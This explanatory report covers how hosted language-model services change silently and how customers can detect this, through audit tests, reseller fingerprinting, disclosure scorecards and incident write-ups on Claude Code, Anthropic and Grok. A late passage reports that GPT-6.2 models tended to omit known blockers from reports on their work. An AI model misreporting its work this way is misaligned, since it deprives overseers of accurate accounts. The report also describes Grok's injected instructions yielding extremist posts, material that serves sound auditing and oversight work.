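5. It shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

Suppose two replies from the same source match at 12 positions on average, and two replies from different sources match at 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9), or 6. If both sources were the same model, mixed pairs would match at about as many positions as same-source pairs, and the distance would be close to zero.

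A test's power is the chance that it flags a service that differs. Against quantized models and models with a watermark (a hidden pattern in the choice of words), the median power was 77.4%. The test was weak at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It always detected a switch to a model from another family, but detected only about three in four switches between similar Llama models.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024, each serving one of four Meta Llama models at one of nine companies. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity's replies were also unusually similar to one another, possibly because the service used a lower temperature than the auditors requested,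 but the test can't identify a cause. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The paper discloses the connection and states that no provider knew of the work before publication.

A service that fails the test is not necessarily worse. On programming tasks, the distance between two services explained only 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. Some pairs were far apart but about equally accurate, often because both were usually wrong, but in different ways.

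### A test that looks like ordinary traffic

A dishonest provider could recognise ten identical requests to continue a Wikipedia article and send them to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that sends each prompt to the service only once and takes its prompts from real conversations. It works as follows:

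1. The auditor sends 100 prompts to the service and generates 100 replies to each prompt with the trusted copy.
2. The trusted copy scores every reply. For each token, it works out where that token came in its own ranking of likely next tokens, and the score is the average logarithm of these ranks. A reply made up entirely of first choices scores zero.
3. For each prompt, the program finds the percentile of the service's score among the 100 trusted scores and breaks ties at random.
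4. It checks whether the 100 percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the two models are the same.

For step 4, the program sorts the n percentiles from smallest to largest and calculates

ω² = 1/(12n) + the sum of ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²,

where rᵢ is the i-th smallest. With 100 prompts, the smallest percentile should be near 0.005, the next near 0.015, and so on. If the service's replies contain too many tokens that the trusted copy thinks unlikely, the percentiles bunch near 1 and ω² is large.

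Zhu and colleagues also considered a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper version. The table shows the chance of detection, averaged over shares of substituted requests from 0% to 100%. Each test used 100 calls to the service.

| Version served | Rank-based test | Model equality test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 39.2% | 21.4% |
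| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 13.2% | 15.8% |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 4.9% | 9.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 4.9% | 4.3% |

The tests aim for a false-alarm rate of 5%, so a detection rate of 4.9% is no better than false alarms alone would produce. A customer may not mind an 8-bit version that a test can't distinguish from the original using 100 replies, though that version could still do worse on rare cases. Both tests were much better at detecting hidden system prompts meant to switch off a model's safety training, with average detection rates above 75%. The comparison puts the model equality test at a slight disadvantage, because here it used only ten prompts instead of 25, and shorter replies.

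The rank-based test was also less sensitive to trivial differences. One company's service left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. The model equality test flagged this service in every trial, but in only 21% of trials after the researchers restored the space.

### Mixed models and hidden probabilities

A provider that substitutes another model for only some replies is much harder to detect. In the model equality test, if a share q of replies comes from another model, the distance is q² times its value under full substitution. Diverting 10% of requests therefore reduces the distance to 1% of that value, and an auditor needs roughly 100 times as many replies to detect it. The provider could also divert requests only at busy times, and an audit run at other times would miss it. Zhu and colleagues did not try their test against a provider that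 knows how the test works and identifies the prompts most likely to reveal the substitution.

Token probabilities would help auditors because they reveal small changes to a model that rarely affect its text. But most services don't return them. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) got them from only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models. A provider that does return them could also store old values and send those to anyone who seems to be testing.

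### Resellers of closed models

An auditor without access to a closed model's weights can still check a reseller by comparing its service with the official one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to audit "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they get it. Customers use them because they are cheaper or because the official service is not available in their country. The researchers found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers and tested three of them on eight models each, including two open-weight models from DeepSeek.

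Zhang and colleagues mainly used fingerprinting, in which a program sends a set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar replies. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. "GPT-5" from two of the services most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But some mismatches would make little sense as cheating. One service's GPT-5 Mini most resembled the full GPT-5, and two services' Gemini 2.0 Flash most resembled the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers treat a match to a different model as evidence of substitution, but not proof.

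The most worrying result was for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. The fingerprint still identified the model correctly at all three, so a customer who checked only its identity would have missed the drop in accuracy. The resellers may have turned off the model's reasoning or cut its replies short, but the study could not establish the cause.

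To measure the tests' error rates, the researchers set up six services, three honest and three that secretly ran another model. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. Model equality testing wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. At these rates, if ten services in 100 substituted a model, model equality testing would flag about eight of those ten and four of the 90 honest ones, so about a third of the flagged services would be honest. All three substitutions in the experiment replaced the whole model. The tests would probably miss a quantized version of the right model more often.

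### Testing only for change

A customer who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic has nothing to compare the official service with. They can only save some replies now, collect more later, and test whether the two sets differ. Gao and colleagues suggest using their test this way. It can show that the service has changed, but not that it served the advertised model in the first place.

A model equality test costs little to run once, but Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly sampling for one costs $146 a year for each endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $0.14 for an alternative they built. Their method works on services that return token probabilities. It sends the letter "x", requests one token, and records the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between calls because of rounding on the server, so the program averages them over many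 calls and checks whether the averages shift. On small open models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

The researchers watched 189 endpoints from ten companies for up to several months and found 37 suspected changes. They could not confirm most of them, so they counted a shift only if it exceeded its recent average by 12 standard deviations. Thirty-four of the 37 affected open models. Two companies replied that they couldn't share details, and two others did not answer. A change in probabilities may come from new hardware or software rather than a new model. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed.

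The researchers found none of the changes at OpenAI, where they tracked 19 endpoints for a combined 6.9 years. At the average rate for all companies, they would have found about six. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's endpoints were steadier than most in 2025, at least in the first token of a reply to "x".

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only text. It looks for "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. The method uses the rounding that makes replies unpredictable, which at temperature zero causes the model to return one token on some calls and the other on the rest. A small change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two replies disappears.

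The method is so sensitive because dividing token scores by a low temperature magnifies small differences between them. Suppose two tokens are tied and an update raises the score of one by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises from 50% to 50.2%, too small a change to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to more than 99.99%. If the tokens had not been close to a tie, the model would have given the same reply before and after the update.

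To find border inputs, the program sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that get differing replies. It then samples five of the kept prompts 50 times each as a reference. Each later check sends these five prompts three times each, 15 calls in total. On small open models, the method detected changes about as well as the best competing method that uses only text, at a thirtieth of the cost.

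On live services, the researchers found border inputs for 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate run, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public change log records one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has twice as many parameters. A developer who didn't read the log would have kept requesting the old model by name and getting replies from the new one.

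The shop may not be able to use either method. OpenAI offers neither a temperature setting nor token probabilities for GPT-6 Astra. Chauvin and colleagues also could not monitor two models whose host hid their reasoning, because they never saw the first token. The shop could adapt the idea by choosing emails that its decision call sometimes approves for payment and sometimes refuses, and rerunning them daily. Decisions on these borderline emails should be the first to shift if the model changes, though the shop would need more than three runs of each to tell a change from random sampling. Since many detectable changes are harmless, the shop should respond to an alarm by rerunning its regression tests before it alters any prompts.

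### What providers disclose

Customers would need fewer of these tests if providers announced their changes. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, define a silent update as a change that affects a system's behaviour without public disclosure. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions about how nine companies document their models. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 points out of 37, and Meta lowest, with 8. The answers to individual questions are more useful to a developer than the totals:

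| What the provider offers | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A published map from each alias to its current snapshot | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way for outsiders to confirm that the served system is the one tested | 0 of 9 |
| Terms that permit outside benchmarking | 3 of 9 |

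The map matters because one alias can cover several releases. Over 19 months, deepseek-chat covered ten documented releases. DeepSeek described them in its release notes, so they were not silent by the scorecard's definition, but a developer's code would have looked the same throughout. Names can confuse even specialists. Abraham and Bucknall give claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias, although Anthropic documents it as a fixed snapshot.

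Safety reports have a similar problem. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while developers use snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report does not link those names to snapshots, so a customer can't tell which snapshot produced the results. Only Anthropic names the snapshot it tested, and even its reports include some results from other internal versions.

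The zero for outside confirmation reflects a demanding standard. A provider can publish a snapshot's name, but the customer still has to trust that this snapshot is running. In principle, the provider could attach a mathematical proof to each reply showing which model produced it, but Chauvin and colleagues note that such proofs take several minutes to generate for a 13-billion-parameter model. Secure hardware that certifies which program it is running may be more practical, but the provider would have to install it.

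Outside testing can also breach a provider's terms. The scorecard counts six of the nine companies as restricting benchmarking, which is a broad reading because only Cohere's terms ban it outright. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) restrict using their services to compete with them, which could extend to benchmarking. A provider is unlikely to invoke such a clause against a shop that tests its own refund prompts, but a company that publishes model comparisons has more reason to worry. Cohere also had the second-highest score, so a provider that documents its models well isn't necessarily open to outside tests.

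One person did all the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently. The scorecard also measures disclosure, not how often behaviour changes, so a company that changed its models every week would score well if it documented the changes carefully.

### The same model at different hosts

Abraham and Bucknall also examined seven hosts, companies that serve models made by others, and found that the same model name can mean different things at different hosts. Microsoft's Azure adds default content filters that OpenAI's own service lacks, so a customer's email about a kettle that "exploded" might pass at OpenAI and be blocked at Azure. Together AI, the only one of the seven to publish the precision it uses, states that it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b at roughly 4-bit precision. Groq serves the same model without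 stating the precision.

Retirement dates also differ between hosts. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed it until September 10. A developer who needs more time to adapt prompts to a new model may be able to get that time by switching hosts, but should rerun the tests on the new host first.

Replicate, another host, identifies each version by a content hash, a code calculated from the files that changes if the files change. The hash identifies the files exactly, but a customer who sees only text can't calculate it and has to trust Replicate to run the version it names. Abraham and Bucknall therefore go slightly too far when they argue that the hash lets an evaluator verify later that the served version is identical to the one tested.

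### What a fixed snapshot guarantees

When a provider offers a fixed snapshot, it promises only that the trained model will not change. That promise is still useful because it rules out what happened with deepseek-chat, and it seems to have held where researchers could check. From June to December 2025, Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in OpenAI's snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06.

The promise does not cover the hidden instructions, filters and reasoning limits around the model, or the rules that route requests between models. None of the nine companies reveals in its replies how it routed a request. Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the seed doesn't stop the provider from changing any of these. If the shop pins a snapshot and its refund decisions still shift, it can check whether its own prompts have changed. If they haven't, it will probably have to ask the provider what changed.

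## Incident reports and studies of developers

Providers sometimes publicly explain why a service changed, usually after customers have complained. An outside auditor can detect a change, but engineers with access to the whole system can often trace it to a single setting, bug or sentence in a prompt.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, is a harness around a Claude model. It keeps the history of a session, adds a system prompt and sets the model's options. In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that the product had got worse. On April 23, it reported in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that three changes to the harness were responsible.

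| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

At high reasoning effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits, so the company made it the default and explained the change in a message inside the product. Users could switch back, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. The company made high effort the default again after users said they would rather wait.

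InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* states that internal testing caught none of the three problems. This is not quite right for the effort setting, because the tests had measured the loss but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it.

The bug came from an attempt to save time. On each turn, the harness sends the model its earlier reasoning, so that the reasons for its previous edits stay available. The server caches recently processed text, which makes the next request faster and cheaper, but deletes it after a period of inactivity. Anthropic wanted to send less text once the cached copy was gone. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the harness was supposed to drop the old reasoning once and then go back to sending the full history. Instead, it dropped the old reasoning on every turn until the session ended.

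The model still had a record of what it had done, but less and less of the reasoning behind it. It forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The server also had to reprocess the text on these turns, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

A harness can safely drop history only if the remaining text is enough to do the job. Laban and Hayashi found that GPT-4o did better when a new prompt left out its earlier replies, but that prompt contained every fact the user had supplied, and the omitted replies were mostly premature guesses. The bug in Claude Code, by contrast, removed the reasons for work that was still unfinished.

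The instruction to write less was meant for Opus 4.7, which is wordier than its predecessor. It limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the instruction for several weeks, found no regressions, and released it with the new model on April 16.

While investigating the complaints, Anthropic's engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, a method called ablation, and used a broader set of evaluations than before. In one evaluation, the instruction lowered the results of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic withdrew the instruction in the next release.

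The 3% drop is uncertain because Anthropic gives neither the size of the evaluation nor its usual variation. If a model passed 80% of 500 tasks, for example, the difference between two independent runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so a single three-point drop would be weak evidence of a real decline. The same drop in two models is stronger evidence, but it appeared in only one of several evaluations, so it could still be chance. Withdrawing the instruction was still sensible because doing so had almost no downside.

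Ablation can also miss a line's effect. If two lines both tell the model to be brief, removing either one may change nothing. Anthropic reports that the length limits caused damage in combination with other changes to the prompt, so their effect may depend on the rest of the prompt. For the shop, ablating a 30-line decision prompt one line at a time on 500 emails would take 15,000 calls, plus 500 for the full prompt. It could avoid most of these calls by testing only the lines it had recently added.

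### Why the tests missed the problems

The changes reached different users at different times. On April 2, a user who resumed an old session at the default setting had both the lower effort and the bug, while one who had chosen high effort and started a new session had neither. From April 10 to 16, none of the three changes affected users who had installed the repaired version. Together, the complaints looked like a broad but inconsistent decline, and at first Anthropic could not distinguish them from the usual variation in user feedback.

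Human and automated code reviews, tests of individual functions, tests of the whole product, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to reveal the bug, which appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Many staff were using a different version from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. One of them, a change to how the product displayed reasoning, hid it in most command-line sessions. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

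Anthropic calls such stale sessions a "corner case", but they were ordinary for the programmer Simon Willison. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a post named after the company's report, Willison (2026) counted 11 open sessions that he had left for an hour or more, and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. He is only one user, but his habits show how a test suite can miss something common if its writers don't work that way. The shop would make the same mistake if its test emails were all first messages, with none from a customer answering a question the next day.

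The three problems affected companies that had built on the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's ready-made kit for building agents, but not customers who called Claude models directly through Anthropic's API, the interface for other companies' software. API customers set the reasoning effort, keep the history and write the system prompt themselves. A developer who adopts a provider's harness saves work but gives up control over these parts of the system.

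### What users could see for themselves

One user, Stella Laurenzo, independently confirmed from her logs that Claude Code's behaviour had changed. InfoQ reports that she audited 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had gone from studying code before changing it to making edits first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Either the lower effort or the lost reasoning could produce this pattern, so she could not have determined from the logs which was responsible.

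Other users doubted parts of Anthropic's explanation. One suspected that the company had dropped old reasoning mainly to cut its own costs, not to reduce waiting. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave another reason for dropping it, saying that resuming a very long session could use up a significant part of a customer's allowance. The bug's dates and mechanism don't show which motive mattered most.

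Another user reported that the instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. He wrote a script to counteract five bad habits that he attributed to the prompt and the model's training, and found that the output improved. This is weaker evidence for Anthropic's diagnosis than InfoQ suggests in treating it as validation, because the script addressed several habits at once and its author was the only judge of the result.

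Users also complained after noticing that Claude Code passes some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, and that only detailed logs show this. The company's report does not discuss the practice. Someone watching the screen can correct a poor result, but one commenter wrote that in an automated chain, nobody may notice it until three tasks later.

### Faults below the prompt

Anthropic had published a similar report in September 2025, but that time the faults were in its servers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, they overlapped in August and early September:

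- **Wrong servers.** From August 5, some short requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long texts. This affected 0.8% of requests until a routine change to the balancing of traffic on August 29 made it worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, the share was 16%.
- **Corrupted output.** From August 25, a misconfiguration sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A few users who asked a question in English found Thai characters in the reply.
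- **Missing tokens.** New code for choosing tokens exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The software sometimes dropped the most probable token altogether.

The last of these goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that its TPU chips occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper fault. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens gave completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault could come and go depending on whether the engineers had debugging tools switched on.

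A developer who pinned a snapshot, wrote careful prompts and called the API directly could still have had all these problems, because they did not come from a change in the model's weights. The host made a large difference, though. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's service. The other two faults affected neither host.

An error in a small share of requests can affect many users. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. If 0.8% of messages were misrouted independently, a user who sent 45 messages would have about a 30% chance of this happening at least once. But the errors were not independent, because a conversation that had reached the wrong server tended to stay there. A few users therefore had a much worse experience than the average suggests, while others had no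 trouble and could not understand the complaints.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so they barely change its score. The company's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not reported. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but nobody connected them with a change made to the traffic that day.

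Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on its live systems, but seven months later it was again explaining problems that its tests had missed. It may still have kept the promise, because a check that queries the model directly can't detect a fault in the software that assembles the prompt. The shop should therefore run its regression tests through the whole harness, in the form customers use, as well as on the model alone.

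### Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers posts on the social network X, had three public failures in 2025 that the company attributed to changes in its instructions. In February, users who read its system prompt found a line telling it to ignore sources that accuse Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, told users that an employee had added the line and that the company removed it once people pointed it out, as Fortune (2025) reported. Because the prompt was public, outsiders could identify the cause by reading it.

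On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in its replies. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, which directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, prevent staff from changing them without a review, and have a team watch for bad replies around the clock.

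After an update at about 11 p.m. on July 7, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that code upstream of the bot had brought back old instructions. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the instructions led the bot to copy the tone and context of the posts it read, including extremist ones. The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

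The promise to publish prompts would not necessarily have helped in July, because other code can add to the instructions a company publishes before they reach the model. The shop can guard against this by having the harness store the complete text of every call with the decision it produced.

In a statement reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". That fairly describes the trigger, since the update changed code and not weights. But models differ widely in how they handle conflicting or hostile text, and another model given the same instructions might have refused to imitate an extremist. To separate the effect of the instructions from that of the model, xAI would have to run the old instructions on several models. Outsiders can't do this without the exact instructions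 and the posts that accompanied them.

### An instruction that reduced omissions

Companies also report cases in which a prompt repaired a model's behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarises OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which the company released in November 2026. Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the alignment evaluations, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. For example, a model might not mention that a file it needed was missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

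According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions added in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. Because the instructions are in the harness, a developer who calls the model directly would have to write similar ones. The shop could test its own instructions by withholding the order record from some test cases and counting how many decisions mention that it was missing. OpenAI is judging its own remedy, but a customer can check the claim with black-box access.

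An instruction written to correct a model's habit can remain in a prompt after newer models no longer have that habit. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that the new model writes more concisely by default and that OpenAI suggests developers revisit prompts that tell it to be concise. Anthropic had a related problem when it also sent limits intended for Opus 4.7 to two older models. It has since added guidance for its staff to apply such instructions only to the model they were written for.

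A strict length limit might also cause a model to leave out obstacles, although this is a guess. The shop could avoid the risk by giving obstacles their own field in the output, exempt from any length limit.

### Failures that nobody reports

Anthropic investigated in both years because users complained, and xAI's failures happened in public. Faults that people don't notice or don't mind are much less likely to lead to an incident report. If a changed prompt made the refund system too generous, few customers would complain.

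The reports also give no failure rates. The 0.8% in Anthropic's 2025 report is the share of Sonnet 4 requests that went to the wrong servers, and many of those may still have received good answers. The companies don't state how many changes they made to prompts and servers without trouble, so readers can't tell whether three harmful changes came out of ten, which would suggest a careless process, or out of a thousand, which would suggest a good one.

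A company's account of its own failure is most believable where it is embarrassing and specific, such as the admission that several weeks of tests missed the harm caused by a short instruction. Statements about motives deserve more caution. Anthropic says it never reduces model quality because of demand, but neither report contains evidence to confirm this.

### How people work with chains

Researchers can also watch people build with a model. For the user study in *AI Chains*, Wu and colleagues recruited 20 people at a large software company, including designers, linguists, data analysts and engineers who did not specialise in machine learning. Half had never written a prompt. Each participant did one of two tasks twice, once with a chain and once in a "sandbox", a single text box with a button to run the model. The order varied between participants. The tasks were to rewrite the blunt presentation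 feedback and to write at least ten varied English and French sentence pairs for a trip to Paris.

Both versions used LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, so any difference came from how people used it. Afterwards they rated each version from 1 to 7:

| Statement | Sandbox | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| It helped me think through the task | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| I had control | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| It felt like collaboration | 4.6 | 5.7 |
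| The result matched the goal | 5.0 | 6.0 |

Two people compared each participant's pair of results without knowing which version had produced which. One preferred the chain's result in 17 of the 20 pairs and the other in 16. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to four would occur only about 1% of the time. The chains took slightly longer on average, 14.6 minutes against 12.4, but that difference could be due to chance.

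The study is less informative about whether chains make a system accurate. The researchers designed the chains for these two tasks, and participants corrected the text between steps, so the raters judged the joint work of a person and a model. Nobody corrects the text between the refund system's calls. LaMDA was also bad at combining tasks. One participant asked it to write new English sentences and translate them in a single prompt, then gave up and wrote the sentences without its help. A current model would do this easily.

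Participants' responses to poor output are probably more lasting evidence. In the sandbox, 51% of their runs repeated the previous one unchanged in the hope of a better result, compared with 36% with the chain. Repeating a run unchanged suits someone who needs one good paragraph, but not a developer whose prompt has to work every time.

The chain also changed how people edited. They refined the model's text in 77% of their edits, compared with 41% in the sandbox, where they more often threw the text away. Some said they were less afraid of side effects with the chain. One participant who had packed all the steps into a single sandbox prompt became "very nervous to edit anything". With a chain, people could keep a result they liked and work on the next step.

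To debug, some participants checked each step's output to find where an error began, and deleted unsuitable travel topics before the next step could use them. Others ran two inputs side by side. One participant noticed that the model wrote better sentences for "accommodation" than for "topics related to public transportation", which suggested shortening the second phrase. Four people set a high temperature for the steps that produced ideas and a low one for translation, which none of them did in the sandbox.

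Nine participants found the chains more complex and harder to learn, and four sometimes lost track of how an edit would affect the final result. Three preferred the sandbox for trying things out.

### How people build their own chains

The participants in that study started from chains somebody else had designed. In *PromptChainer*, Wu and colleagues studied how people build their own. They first worked for three months with two software engineers and three designers, who built chains without help and reported what went wrong. They then built a visual tool and gave it to three designers and a developer at Google, each of whom brought an idea for an application.

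All four built a working chain in an hour-long session, and the chains averaged 5.5 steps. One began by laying out empty steps for the whole job. The other three worked on one step at a time. One of these three tested each step carefully before going on, while the other two made rough drafts of the steps and left refining them for later.

Much of the work went into connecting the model calls. The eight chains, including those from the earlier trials, contained 27 model calls and 17 pieces of ordinary code that filtered the model's text or changed its format. To find errors, people could use the tool to test one step with made-up inputs, run the whole chain and read a log of every output, or pause the chain and correct a step's output before it continued. Correcting an output helps show whether the next step is itself faulty or failed because its input was wrong, which a final score doesn't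 distinguish.

People split their tasks partly to get around the model's weaknesses, but also to make the steps reusable and to have options to choose from. One participant could have asked directly for summer holiday activities, but instead built a general idea generator followed by a summer filter, so that the season could be changed later. Another had the model propose three story outlines because he often did not like the first one best.

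A sample of four people who chose their own tasks can't show how common these habits are or whether they lead to better software. Both studies also ended after a single session, before anyone had to maintain a prompt, explain it to a colleague or move it to a new model.

### Rules for changing a prompt

The changes Anthropic announced in April 2026 give some idea of how a large company maintains prompts after launch. For every change to Claude Code's system prompt, Anthropic will run a broad set of evaluations on each model and continue to test the effect of removing individual lines. New software makes prompt changes easier to review and audit. Changes that might make the model less capable will go to a few users for a while before everyone gets them. More of the staff will also use the same version as the public.

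The company is also giving its automatic code reviewer more context. When engineers gave Opus 4.7 the faulty code behind the caching bug and the related code it needed, the model found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. One known bug is a small test, and a reviewer that finds it may also raise many false alarms.

These are plans, and Anthropic has not published a comparison of incidents before and after them. But the shop could easily copy most of them. For each change to a prompt, it could record the date, the old and new text, the reason, the model it was written for and the test results. It could then use the new prompt on one email in 20 for a week and compare the share of refunds approved under each prompt. If complaints rose later, the staff could check them against the dated list of changes.
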